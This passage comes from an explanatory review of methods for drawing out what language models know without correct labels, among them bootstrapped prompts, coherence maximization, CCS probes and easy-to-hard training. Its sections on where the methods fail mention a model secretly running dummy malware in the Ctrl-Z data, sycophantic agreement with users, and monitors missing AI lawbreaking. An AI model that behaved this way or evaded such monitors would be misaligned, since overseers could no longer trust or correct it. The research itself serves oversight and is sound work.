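| Random labels or scrambled solutions | 43.8 | 2.5 | 38.9 |
| Gold labels | 61.1 | 29.1 | 62.2 |
| Bootstrapped labels | 61.4 | 33.4 | 64.2 |

Random labels were much less useful here than in the 2026 experiments. Across both models and three prompt lengths, they recovered between 15 and 70 percent of the gap on the ordinary tasks. With 77 possible labels, a random label has only a 1 in 77 chance of being right, so almost every label in the prompt is wrong. Longer prompts made accuracy worse in this case. Bootstrapping still recovered from this start, because the model's confident answers were much more accurate than its answers on average.

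The method did not recover from every faulty starting prompt. When the solutions in the first prompt were unrelated to their questions, accuracy on GSM8K started at 3.9 percent and fell to 2.8 percent after four rounds. With every other faulty prompt that Liu and colleagues tried, accuracy ended above 50 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for gold examples.

Bootstrapping's win over gold labels came from an uneven comparison, because the gold prompts used random examples while bootstrapping chose the ones the model was most confident about. A fair comparison would choose gold examples in the same way. Extra rounds of bootstrapping also stopped helping. The model's confidence in the chosen examples rose and then levelled off, but their accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell, so an overseer watching only confidence could not tell when to stop.

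Shrivastava and colleagues used a simpler version. They took the model's zero-shot predictions and put eight of them in a prompt, half "True" and half "False". They used that prompt to label a new batch, then put 128 of the new labels in the final prompt. Performance on TruthfulQA improved with each round, while performance on GSM8K didn't improve much until the second. Keeping only confident predictions made little difference after two rounds.

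A rough calculation suggests that better label accuracy can't explain all of the gain. On GSM8K, labels that were half right gave 61 percent accuracy and perfect ones gave 68. If accuracy rises in a straight line between those points, each round turns a share *a* of correct labels into

$$a_{\text{next}} = 0.54 + 0.14\,a$$

When the starting labels are random, the rounds give 61.0, 62.5 and 62.8 percent, then stop improving about 70 percent of the way from zero-shot to gold. Bootstrapping combined with consistency rules recovered at least 83 percent of that gap on all three datasets. Some of the difference arises because the rules improve the labels directly. The rest may arise because a model's own mistakes seem to do less harm in its prompt than random ones.

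### Enforcing consistency

Some sets of answers can't all be right. If reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final numbers differ. An experimenter can use such rules to correct labels without knowing the answers.

Suppose a model scores each claim by how much more it favours "True" than "False". It gives "A is better than B" a score of 1.2 and "B is better than A" a score of 0.8. Both scores are positive, so both claims would be labelled true if judged separately, but they contradict each other. Labelling only the higher-scoring claim true resolves the contradiction and cancels the model's general bias towards answering "True". That bias is one reason a zero-shot model can appear to know much less than it does.

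For GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues took the highest-scoring solution to each problem and, if its score was above zero, marked it and every solution with the same final number as true. They marked all other solutions as false. On Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected this way nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels. The rules apply only while labelling the training data, since a user who asks about a single answer has nothing to compare it with.

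### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues combine these ideas in a more elaborate method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It looks for the set of labels that fit together best, according to the model. The main part of the score is *mutual predictability*:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

To compute it, the method hides one label *y*ᵢ, puts all the other examples in the prompt, and measures the probability the model assigns to the hidden label for input *x*ᵢ. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities.

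The four earlier statements about bats and copper can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. If all four labels are correct, the model might give each one a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, for a total log probability of 4 ln 0.9, or −0.42. If "Copper conducts electricity" is labeled "False", that label might get 0.2 and the other three only 0.7 each, because the examples no longer fit one clear task. The total then drops to ln 0.2 + 3 ln 0.7, or −2.68.

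Labelling everything "True" could beat both. After three "True" labels a model may expect a fourth with a probability of 0.95, which gives −0.21. So the full score subtracts the number of contradictions, *I*(*D*):

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50. In the example, the correct labels score 50 × (−0.42), or about −21. The wrong, all-"True" labels still score higher, at about −10 before the penalty and −12 after it. The penalty is 2 because the formula counts the one contradiction, calling bats both blind and sighted, in each direction. In practice, too, maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

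The search has five steps:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, giving strong preference to those linked by a rule to examples that already have labels.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current set.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
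5. Accept the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, accept it with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. The search can also relabel earlier examples. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

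### Comparison with gold and human labels

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models given three kinds of label. The first column uses gold labels for every task except Alpaca, where it uses one human annotator's label per example.

| Task | Gold or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 65.2 |
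| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

ICM scored within about a point of gold labels on the three tasks that had them. It beat the human labels on Alpaca by 2.5 points. On all four tasks, it beat labels from GPT-4o, a larger model with extensive training on human feedback.

Wen and colleagues also built a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and they trained a reward model on those labels and used it for reinforcement learning. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the assistant about equal on average to one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, reported the stronger result that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its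 human-supervised counterpart. Both versions used a model to rate the assistants, so the results depend on that model's judgments.

ICM can't recover a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes any poem containing the word "sun" and used ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label which of two poems was better. The labels matched the person's preferences no more often than chance.

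### Does the search add anything?

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the parts of ICM separately, without the explicit search for mutual predictability. The table shows how much of the performance gap each simple method recovered across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. For fine-tuning, the gap is the difference in performance between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on gold labels.

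| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning runs, the model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated weights. With a training set of about 2,000 examples, this nearly matched gold labels.

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM, while Shrivastava and colleagues credit bootstrapping and consistency. The two explanations overlap, because bootstrapping chooses each label in light of earlier ones and so tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it. It is still unclear whether ICM's search improves on a few rounds of prompting, which take less compute. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post, a mentor of the follow-up project reported becoming "more skeptical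 that mutual predictability is load-bearing", and another reader who had replicated the method also found that consistency mattered more.

Wen and colleagues' largest experiment, for the Claude assistant, supports the same conclusion. The production data was too long for ICM's prompts, so they split the examples into groups. For each group, they fine-tuned a model on the labels of all the other groups and used it to relabel that group. They corrected contradictions in favour of the most confident answer. This procedure is very close to bootstrapping with consistency rules, because it has no acceptance test and never computes ICM's score.

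### Trouble reproducing the search

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM with Wen and colleagues' published code, it did not reach the reported accuracy. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at around 65 percent and fell to 60. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

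The original authors confirmed that the settings matched theirs, which makes a simple configuration error less likely but leaves the collapse unexplained. Before publication, one of them had independently replicated the findings on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using different code. The two papers share an author, Fabien Roger. Because the search didn't run properly, the follow-up took ICM's scores from the original paper, where the prompts still ended in a space. The simple methods were tested with better prompts, so small differences in their favour are weak evidence that they outperform ICM.

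The search is also slow. Every proposed change requires a prediction for each label already in the set, so labelling *n* examples takes at least *n*²/2 predictions, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

On TruthfulQA, some information about the truth also leaked into the supposedly label-free method, because the consistency rule grouped answers to the same question by their true labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false, so the rule required all four to have the same label. A model that knows Rome is a capital could therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about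 it. The four answers also contradict one another, which makes "all true" look improbable. The leak probably doesn't account for most of ICM's result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse without the rule. But it makes ICM's near-parity with gold labels less convincing on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K.

### Why a model's own mistakes do less harm

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, got ICM to work on new tasks, such as predicting how people in a given country or political party answer survey questions. They ran the search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring labels, which guards against a bad run without needing correct answers. Feng was also an author of the original ICM paper.

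With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on surveys from different countries was 71.7 percent with ICM labels and 71.2 percent with gold labels. On US political surveys, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0. Mahbub and colleagues then changed some of ICM's labels at random while keeping the share of correct labels the same. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both sets of surveys, returning to the zero-shot level on the cross-country set. Wen and colleagues had found a similar difference between model-made and random errors.

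Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than accuracy. Their results also fit a more modest reading, that coherent labels preserve what the model already believes, true or false. If ICM mislabels a question, the model would probably have got similar questions wrong anyway, so showing it the error does little harm, whereas a random error contradicts something the model had right. On this reading, the labels' coherence is no evidence that they are correct. The smallest model tested, OLMo-3 7B, did worse with ICM labels than with no examples on three of four datasets, presumably because its beliefs were unreliable to begin with.

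Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of where the supervision comes from. They define coherence as the joint probability of a whole set of answers: the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A pretrained model assigns high joint probability to sets of answers that resemble the world described in its training text. Their method chooses the answers that maximise

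$$\text{accuracy on } N \text{ labelled examples} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 p(\text{answers}) + c}{2N}}$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on how certain the guarantee should be. The less coherent the answers, the larger the penalty. They prove that, among penalties of this kind, one built on the distribution closest to the real data gives the best worst-case guarantee, and a pretrained model is the closest one available in practice. But the formula divides by *N*, so it has no meaning with zero labels. For the fully label-free case, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture.

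Their definition also reveals a weakness in mutual predictability. In the earlier illustration of flipped labels, the starting odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth and the error rate was 10 percent. For 100 statements, the joint probability of the correct labels is 1,000 times that of the fully flipped ones. Mutual predictability nevertheless scores both sets at about −10.5, because 99 flipped labels are enough evidence to predict the hundredth. Real models favour the correct labels to some extent, since Kossen and colleagues found them less confident in flipped labels even after many examples.

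### Larger training sets

Most of these comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and Shrivastava and colleagues got a different result when they used roughly 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points. The label-free methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some fell to near-chance accuracy, between 50 and 55 percent, within one or two passes through the data.

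They take the extra 10 points as a sign that large fine-tuning runs teach the model something new. The model's own labels can identify the task, but they can't supply facts or skills it lacks. Wen and colleagues' results with reward models fit this account. When they trained Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 examples, human labels gave better results on average than ICM labels. On two hard tests, the model trained on human labels scored 66 percent, while most others scored near chance. Training on only 512 human labels gave worse results than training on 5,000 of the model's own labels.

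But the gain doesn't prove that the model learned anything new. Mallen and Belrose found that 1,024 gold examples did not reliably elicit what Llama 3 8B knew. The GSM8K experiment used a model of that size, so some of the later improvement could have come from elicitation that needed more data. Either way, someone with 30,000 reliable labels should use them, but an overseer who can't judge the answers doesn't have that option.

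The collapse seems to come from training on labels that change along with the model. Generating a fixed set of labels before training prevented this, but then the larger dataset was no better than the small one. The same problem has occurred in reinforcement learning when a model's most common answer is treated as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose and then fell quickly, and the answers used as labels had begun to get worse before it fell. Excluding the wrong labels from training kept the model stable, but that requires knowing which ones are wrong.

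*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to changes that push every answer the same way, such as a growing preference for "True". Every problem adds a little to such a bias, but what the model learns about a particular problem is reinforced only by that problem. The bias therefore gains an advantage as the dataset grows, and collapse was worse with larger training sets. This may explain why Shrivastava and colleagues' models collapsed with 30,000 examples but not with 2,000, though they did not test for it. Balancing the answers did not fully solve the problem, because the instability moved to another shared pattern. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still haven't settled when label-free reinforcement learning works.

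Researchers also disagree about whether label-free methods will help with models that know more than people do. In a forum discussion, Wen argued that they "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple methods they tested to do so. They used balanced datasets in which every question had a definite answer and no other feature was more salient to the model than the truth. Canavan and colleagues found that existing methods did significantly worse without those conditions.

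## What happens when a false belief is more salient than the truth?

A method that uses no correct labels tends to find whatever pattern is most salient to the model. On standard benchmarks that pattern usually matches the truth, but on other data it can instead match a popular belief, a political leaning or the opinion of someone in the prompt. Explicitly asking the model for the truth often doesn't prevent this.

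The three conditions that Canavan and colleagues identified all make ordinary benchmarks easier. If no other feature is more salient than the truth, the first pattern a method finds is the right one. If the training examples are balanced, a method can sort them into two equal groups. If every example has a definite answer, a method never has to express uncertainty.

A misconception that the overseer shares with most people violates the first condition. The model can then sort statements by truth or by popular belief, and both give consistent answers. When an overseer labels the examples, as few as two misconceptions can shift a model towards popular belief. Without labels, the outcome depends on which pattern is more salient.

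### Why consistency is not enough

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth from consistency alone. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a linear probe without telling it which statements are true. For each question, it reads the model's hidden states for two texts, such as "Are bats blind? Yes" and "Are bats blind? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for the probe with the lowest average loss:

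$$L = \left[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right]^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

Here *p*yes and *p*no are the probabilities the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" texts being true. The first term is zero when these probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The table shows the loss for "Are bats blind?" under four possible probes.

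| What the probe tracks | *p*yes | *p*no | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Popular belief | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question begins with a vowel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first three probes score equally well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any division of questions into two groups would score the same. They don't prove that a linear probe can represent every such division, or show which division training will find.

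CCS nevertheless did fairly well on ten ordinary datasets. It got 71.2 percent of answers right on average across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for zero-shot prompting and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. But Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which drops the consistency requirement and takes the direction along which the paired hidden states differ most. It still got 70.1 percent, which suggests that CCS worked mainly because the truth was prominent in those datasets.

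Farquhar and colleagues then made something else prominent by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, which they gave to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The label-free probes did no better than chance at judging the reviews. PCA and many of the CCS probes mostly detected which word the prompt ended with. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still there.

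In a second experiment, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which makes this result less surprising. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. A third experiment had no explicit opinion to match. In its examples, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer for new texts about companies, though PCA mostly stayed accurate.

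Farquhar and colleagues also tested real misconceptions, using TruthfulQA. With a plain prompt, the probes on Chinchilla were not very accurate. Accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoided common myths, though this effect was less systematic in the other models they tried. They treat that instruction as an irrelevant detail that would not affect a real truth detector. It seems quite relevant, though, since it indicates whether the user wants the truth or the popular answer.

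### An approving professor

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to prompting as well as probes, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, and bootstrapped prompts. For comparison, they used gold labels both in prompts and to train probes.

In the most controlled test, the model saw two solutions to a GSM8K maths problem, one right and one wrong, and judged whether the first was better. The researchers then added a feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random:

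- a line saying that a professor had given the same answer as that solution
- extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops
- a change from the present tense to the past or future

Adding the professor lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by at most 2.

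A drop of 10 points means that the professor changed a lot of answers, because the professor was right half the time. For example, a method that gets 70 percent of pairs right without the professor would fall to 60 percent if it followed the professor on half of the pairs and answered the rest as before (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70). The professor had this effect even though the professor's line began with "I'm not sure" and nothing in the prompt asked the model to agree.

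In two other datasets, the competing feature was part of the text. One of them, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method mostly agreed with the political labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as it should. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

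Civil Comments is a dataset of comments from news sites. The task was to say whether a comment was sexually explicit. For every method without gold labels for this task except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

LIAR provides weaker evidence than the maths test that a salient feature hides something the model knows. A model of this size may not know whether many of the LIAR statements are true, and political leaning is usually easier to judge from the wording. In the maths test, by contrast, the same model did better on the same problems when the professor was absent.

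The study compares prompting with probing, not fine-tuning. It shows that prompting can fail when another feature is more salient, but not whether fine-tuning would fail more or less often. The earlier weak-to-strong experiment, which fine-tuned students on questions containing their supervisor's opinion, can't settle this because its training labels rewarded agreement with the supervisor. A zero-shot prompt has no labels that reward agreement with the professor.

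### Training sets with few false examples

An unbalanced training set is a particular problem for CCS because it subtracts averages. Suppose "Yes" adds 5 to some number in the hidden state, a true text adds 1, and a false text subtracts 1. If half of the "Yes" texts are true, their average is 5, and subtracting it leaves 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If all of them are true, their average is 6, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every text, so the probe has no difference between true and false to learn from.

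By this argument, a training set of only wrong solutions should be just as bad as one of only right solutions. On GSM8K, however, CCS and PCA did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, and much worse with only right ones. Canavan and colleagues call the result with only wrong solutions surprising and don't explain it.

They also tested the malicious-code problem described earlier with a dataset called Ctrl-Z. Each example is a series of ten computer commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini, which was either doing a task honestly or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on the command data. It reached 0.87 on Llama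 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with balanced data could reach 0.75.

Most of these scores are poor for this dataset, which has an easy shortcut. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58 percent of the safe examples and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that used only this difference would rank 58 percent of safe examples correctly and guess on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.79. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that label-free methods did badly even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length.

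### Questions without a correct answer

An overseer would also want to know when the model is unsure. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Good scores would be very high for right solutions, very low for wrong ones, and in between for opinions. They measured this with

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

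where *G* stands for the scores on maths, *P* for the scores on politics, Var for variance and μ for the average. Suppose the maths scores are evenly split between 2 and −2. If every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 1. If the opinions are also split between 2 and −2, it falls to 0.5, because the method is as sure about politics as about arithmetic. If every opinion scores 4, it falls to 0.33, because the method is mainly separating politics from maths.

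With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but all the label-free and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60 percent. CCS separated the two subjects, as in the last example. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A probe trained on gold labels, with a target of 0.5 for opinions, did much better, so the model's hidden states contained the distinction.

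Few real datasets would mix two such different subjects, and the contrast probably made it easier for CCS to find the wrong pattern. The bootstrapping result is more worrying because the model gave consistent answers to questions that have no correct answer, and consistency normally looks like a good sign.

### Labelling only the easy questions

An overseer who can't judge hard questions may still be able to label easy ones correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether easy labels are enough to get a model to answer hard questions, mainly with the base version of Llama 2 70B. They used in-context learning with 8 or 10 examples, a linear classifier trained on hidden states with 160 examples, and fine-tuning on 160 examples with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision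 to save memory.

They measured the *supervision gap recovered*, which is the share of the benefit of hard training examples that easy ones also provide:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{hard} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. On college science and maths questions, for example, Llama scored 48.3 percent zero-shot, 53.5 with high-school examples in the prompt and 53.6 with college examples, so SGR was 5.2/5.3, or 0.98. The table gives SGR for each route.

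| Test, and what makes a question hard | In-context learning | Linear classifier | QLoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science: grade level | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| School science: expert rating | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| School science: type of thinking required | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| High-school to college science and maths | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| General-knowledge puzzles: number of facts to combine | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
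| GSM8K: number of reasoning steps | 0.80 | not tested | 0.50 |

In-context learning recovered more of the gap than fine-tuning on the last three tests and less on the first three, but this is not good evidence that either method is better. The 95 percent confidence interval for in-context learning is about ±0.6 on the college questions and GSM8K and ±0.9 on the puzzles, which is wider than any difference between the methods. Each method also has its own ceiling, so a higher SGR doesn't imply higher accuracy.

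Hase and colleagues also tried prompts with trivial questions, such as which of cheese, apples, carrots and bread is usually yellow. On the college questions and the puzzles, with two different models, these prompts gave 55 to 75 percent of the improvement that easy examples gave. Hase and colleagues emphasise the remaining 25 to 45 percent, which shows that examples do more than teach the format.

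Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones are labeled less accurately. Hase and colleagues assumed that an overseer makes twice as many errors on hard questions as on easy ones. When they trained a linear classifier and tested it on college-level questions, easy examples worked better once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong. They didn't repeat this comparison with prompting or fine-tuning.

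If the overseer of the hundred statements labelled only the easy ones, they would leave out the 30 misconceptions. This would avoid teaching the model the overseer's errors, but the labels would fit truth and popular belief equally well, as happened with the direct translator and the human simulator. Including a few popular myths that the overseer knows to be false would distinguish the two. Hase and colleagues' hard questions required more knowledge or more reasoning steps, so their results don't show how a model would choose between truth and popular belief.

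### When easy and hard questions differ more

Easy examples become less useful as the difficulty gap between them and the test questions widens. Hase and colleagues prompted Llama with easier science questions and tested it on college-level ones. SGR was 74 percent with eighth-grade examples and 57 percent with third-grade examples. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 53.5 percent with high-school examples to 51.3 percent with third-grade ones.

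Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much more pessimistic. They estimated the difficulty of questions from the answers of thousands of language models, sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training helped most on levels close to the training level. As the gap between training and test levels grew, accuracy fell, sometimes below zero-shot accuracy.

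This conflicts with Hase and colleagues' results less than it seems to. Kordi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to answer questions, so fine-tuning had less to elicit and could do more damage. They also found that questions people consider easy range across nearly all levels of difficulty for models. An overseer who labels the questions people find easy would therefore train the model on a mixture of difficulties, which is closer to Hase and colleagues' experiment. Kordi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether prompting has the same problem.

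Probes trained on easy statements have similar limits. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes ranked nearly every negated statement the wrong way round, much like the earlier geography probe. In the middle layers they handled negation well, so some of these failures come from using the wrong layer. But probes generalised much worse to statements that required several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list are in Germany.

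Agreement with a mistaken user is even harder to detect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and maths questions, then asked again after a user with impressive qualifications had proposed an answer. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements were poor at detecting when a model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC was 0.74 on the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 on the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the internal directions for lying and for agreeing with a user overlap substantially but are not identical, which could explain why the probes do better than chance but not well.

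Adding examples of this agreement to the training data largely solved the problem. An overseer might be able to collect such examples without knowing any correct answers, since asking the same question twice shows whether the model changed its answer to suit the user. But the overseer would have to suspect in advance that agreement is the competing pattern.

### Combining several methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for hard questions and an ordinary loss for labelled easy ones. They hoped the hard questions would reveal the patterns salient to the model and the labels on easy ones would rule out the wrong patterns.

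The other approach was to combine 128 or 256 probes, either random or PCA directions, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. In one version, a probe that agreed with the group so far on more than half of the examples got a positive vote, and any other probe got a negative one. This can't help much if most of the probes track the same wrong pattern. Another version weighted each probe by how well it did on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 there got about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

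Neither approach was reliable. On LIAR, ensembles of PCA probes followed the facts instead of political leaning, but on Civil Comments they followed toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content. On the maths problems mixed with political opinions, the ensemble weighted by easy questions was less accurate than it could have been. A different way of subtracting averages, meant to remove distracting features, didn't noticeably help CCS or PCA ignore the professor.

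An overseer without correct answers could not have told that the PCA ensemble worked on one dataset and failed on the other. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden until they cause serious harm, for example when someone uses these methods to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. They recommend testing new methods on datasets that have known answers and deliberately include the difficulties expected in real use.

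## Can the two routes be combined?

Combining the two routes did better in several tests than fine-tuning directly on the overseer's labels. A prompt can help correct the labels before training, make the task clearer during training, or account for the overseer's mistakes so that fitting the labels requires less change to the weights. None of these methods reliably removes a mistake that the model shares with its overseer.

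### Relabelling before training

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* describes a method in which the strong model rewrites the weak answers before it trains on them:

1. Choose a few weakly labelled examples. The experiments used between two and five.
2. Put them in a prompt to the strong model, followed by another question from the dataset, without its weak answer.
3. Keep the strong model's answer as the new label, and do the same for the other questions.
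4. Fine-tune the strong model on the new labels.

One test used weak models to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate. Falcon 7B, told to answer like a pirate, wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. With other pirate answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the right name, Paul Newman, in the same style.

Fine-tuning directly on the weak answers also taught the style, but it lowered the content scores to well below those of the untrained model. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", one model trained this way told the user, in pirate style, to come up with the words and gave none itself. Another answered that porcupines attack by shooting their quills, which is a popular myth.

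The researchers explain the loss with a lower bound on the trained model's error. Without a smaller third term, it is

$$\text{error} \ge \gamma^2 W + (1-\gamma)^2 S$$

where *W* is the weak model's squared error, *S* is the untrained strong model's squared error, and γ is how far training moves the strong model towards the weak one, from 0 to 1. If *W* and *S* are both 1, the bound is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 halfway between them. It never reaches zero, because the method only mixes two models that are both wrong.

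Applying the bound separately to style and content shows why the scores moved in opposite directions. The weak model has the right style, so the best γ for style is 1. The untrained strong model has much better content, so the best γ for content is close to 0, and training halfway adds a quarter of the weak model's squared error. Relabelling avoids a compromise between the two values by taking only the style from the weak answers.

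The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 10, averaged here over four weak teachers. GPT-4o judged the answers to 100 questions from each benchmark. In the chain, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the weak model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini then trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. The doubled data included each question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's own. Doubling the data stood in for the confidence loss, which the researchers could not apply without access to the model's weights.

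| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Chain of models | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Doubled data | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The content score covers helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy, so an answer can score low without being false. Still, relabelling was the only method that kept the content while teaching much of the style.

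On maths problems from GSM8K and MATH, training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on solutions from any of the three weak teachers never improved it and often made it substantially worse. Training on relabelled solutions improved it, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even from those. The researchers argue that weak supervision has worked only if the model ends up better than it was with no supervision, whereas Burns and colleagues compared their students with the supervisor. The researchers' standard is fair for these models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had already learned to answer questions, so weak supervision could harm its performance more than that of the base models Burns and colleagues used.

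### When the prompt teaches the mistake

Relabelling depends on the strong model inferring the right task from wrong examples. In the framework's theory, the weight left on any other task shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{other}}}{\alpha_{\text{right}}}\, e^{-n\rho}$$

where the α's are the weights the model gives each task before it sees any examples, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and ρ is smaller for worse teachers. If the model starts at 1,000 to 1 against talking like a pirate and ρ is 2, five demonstrations reduce this quantity to about 0.05. If ρ is 1, it takes ten.

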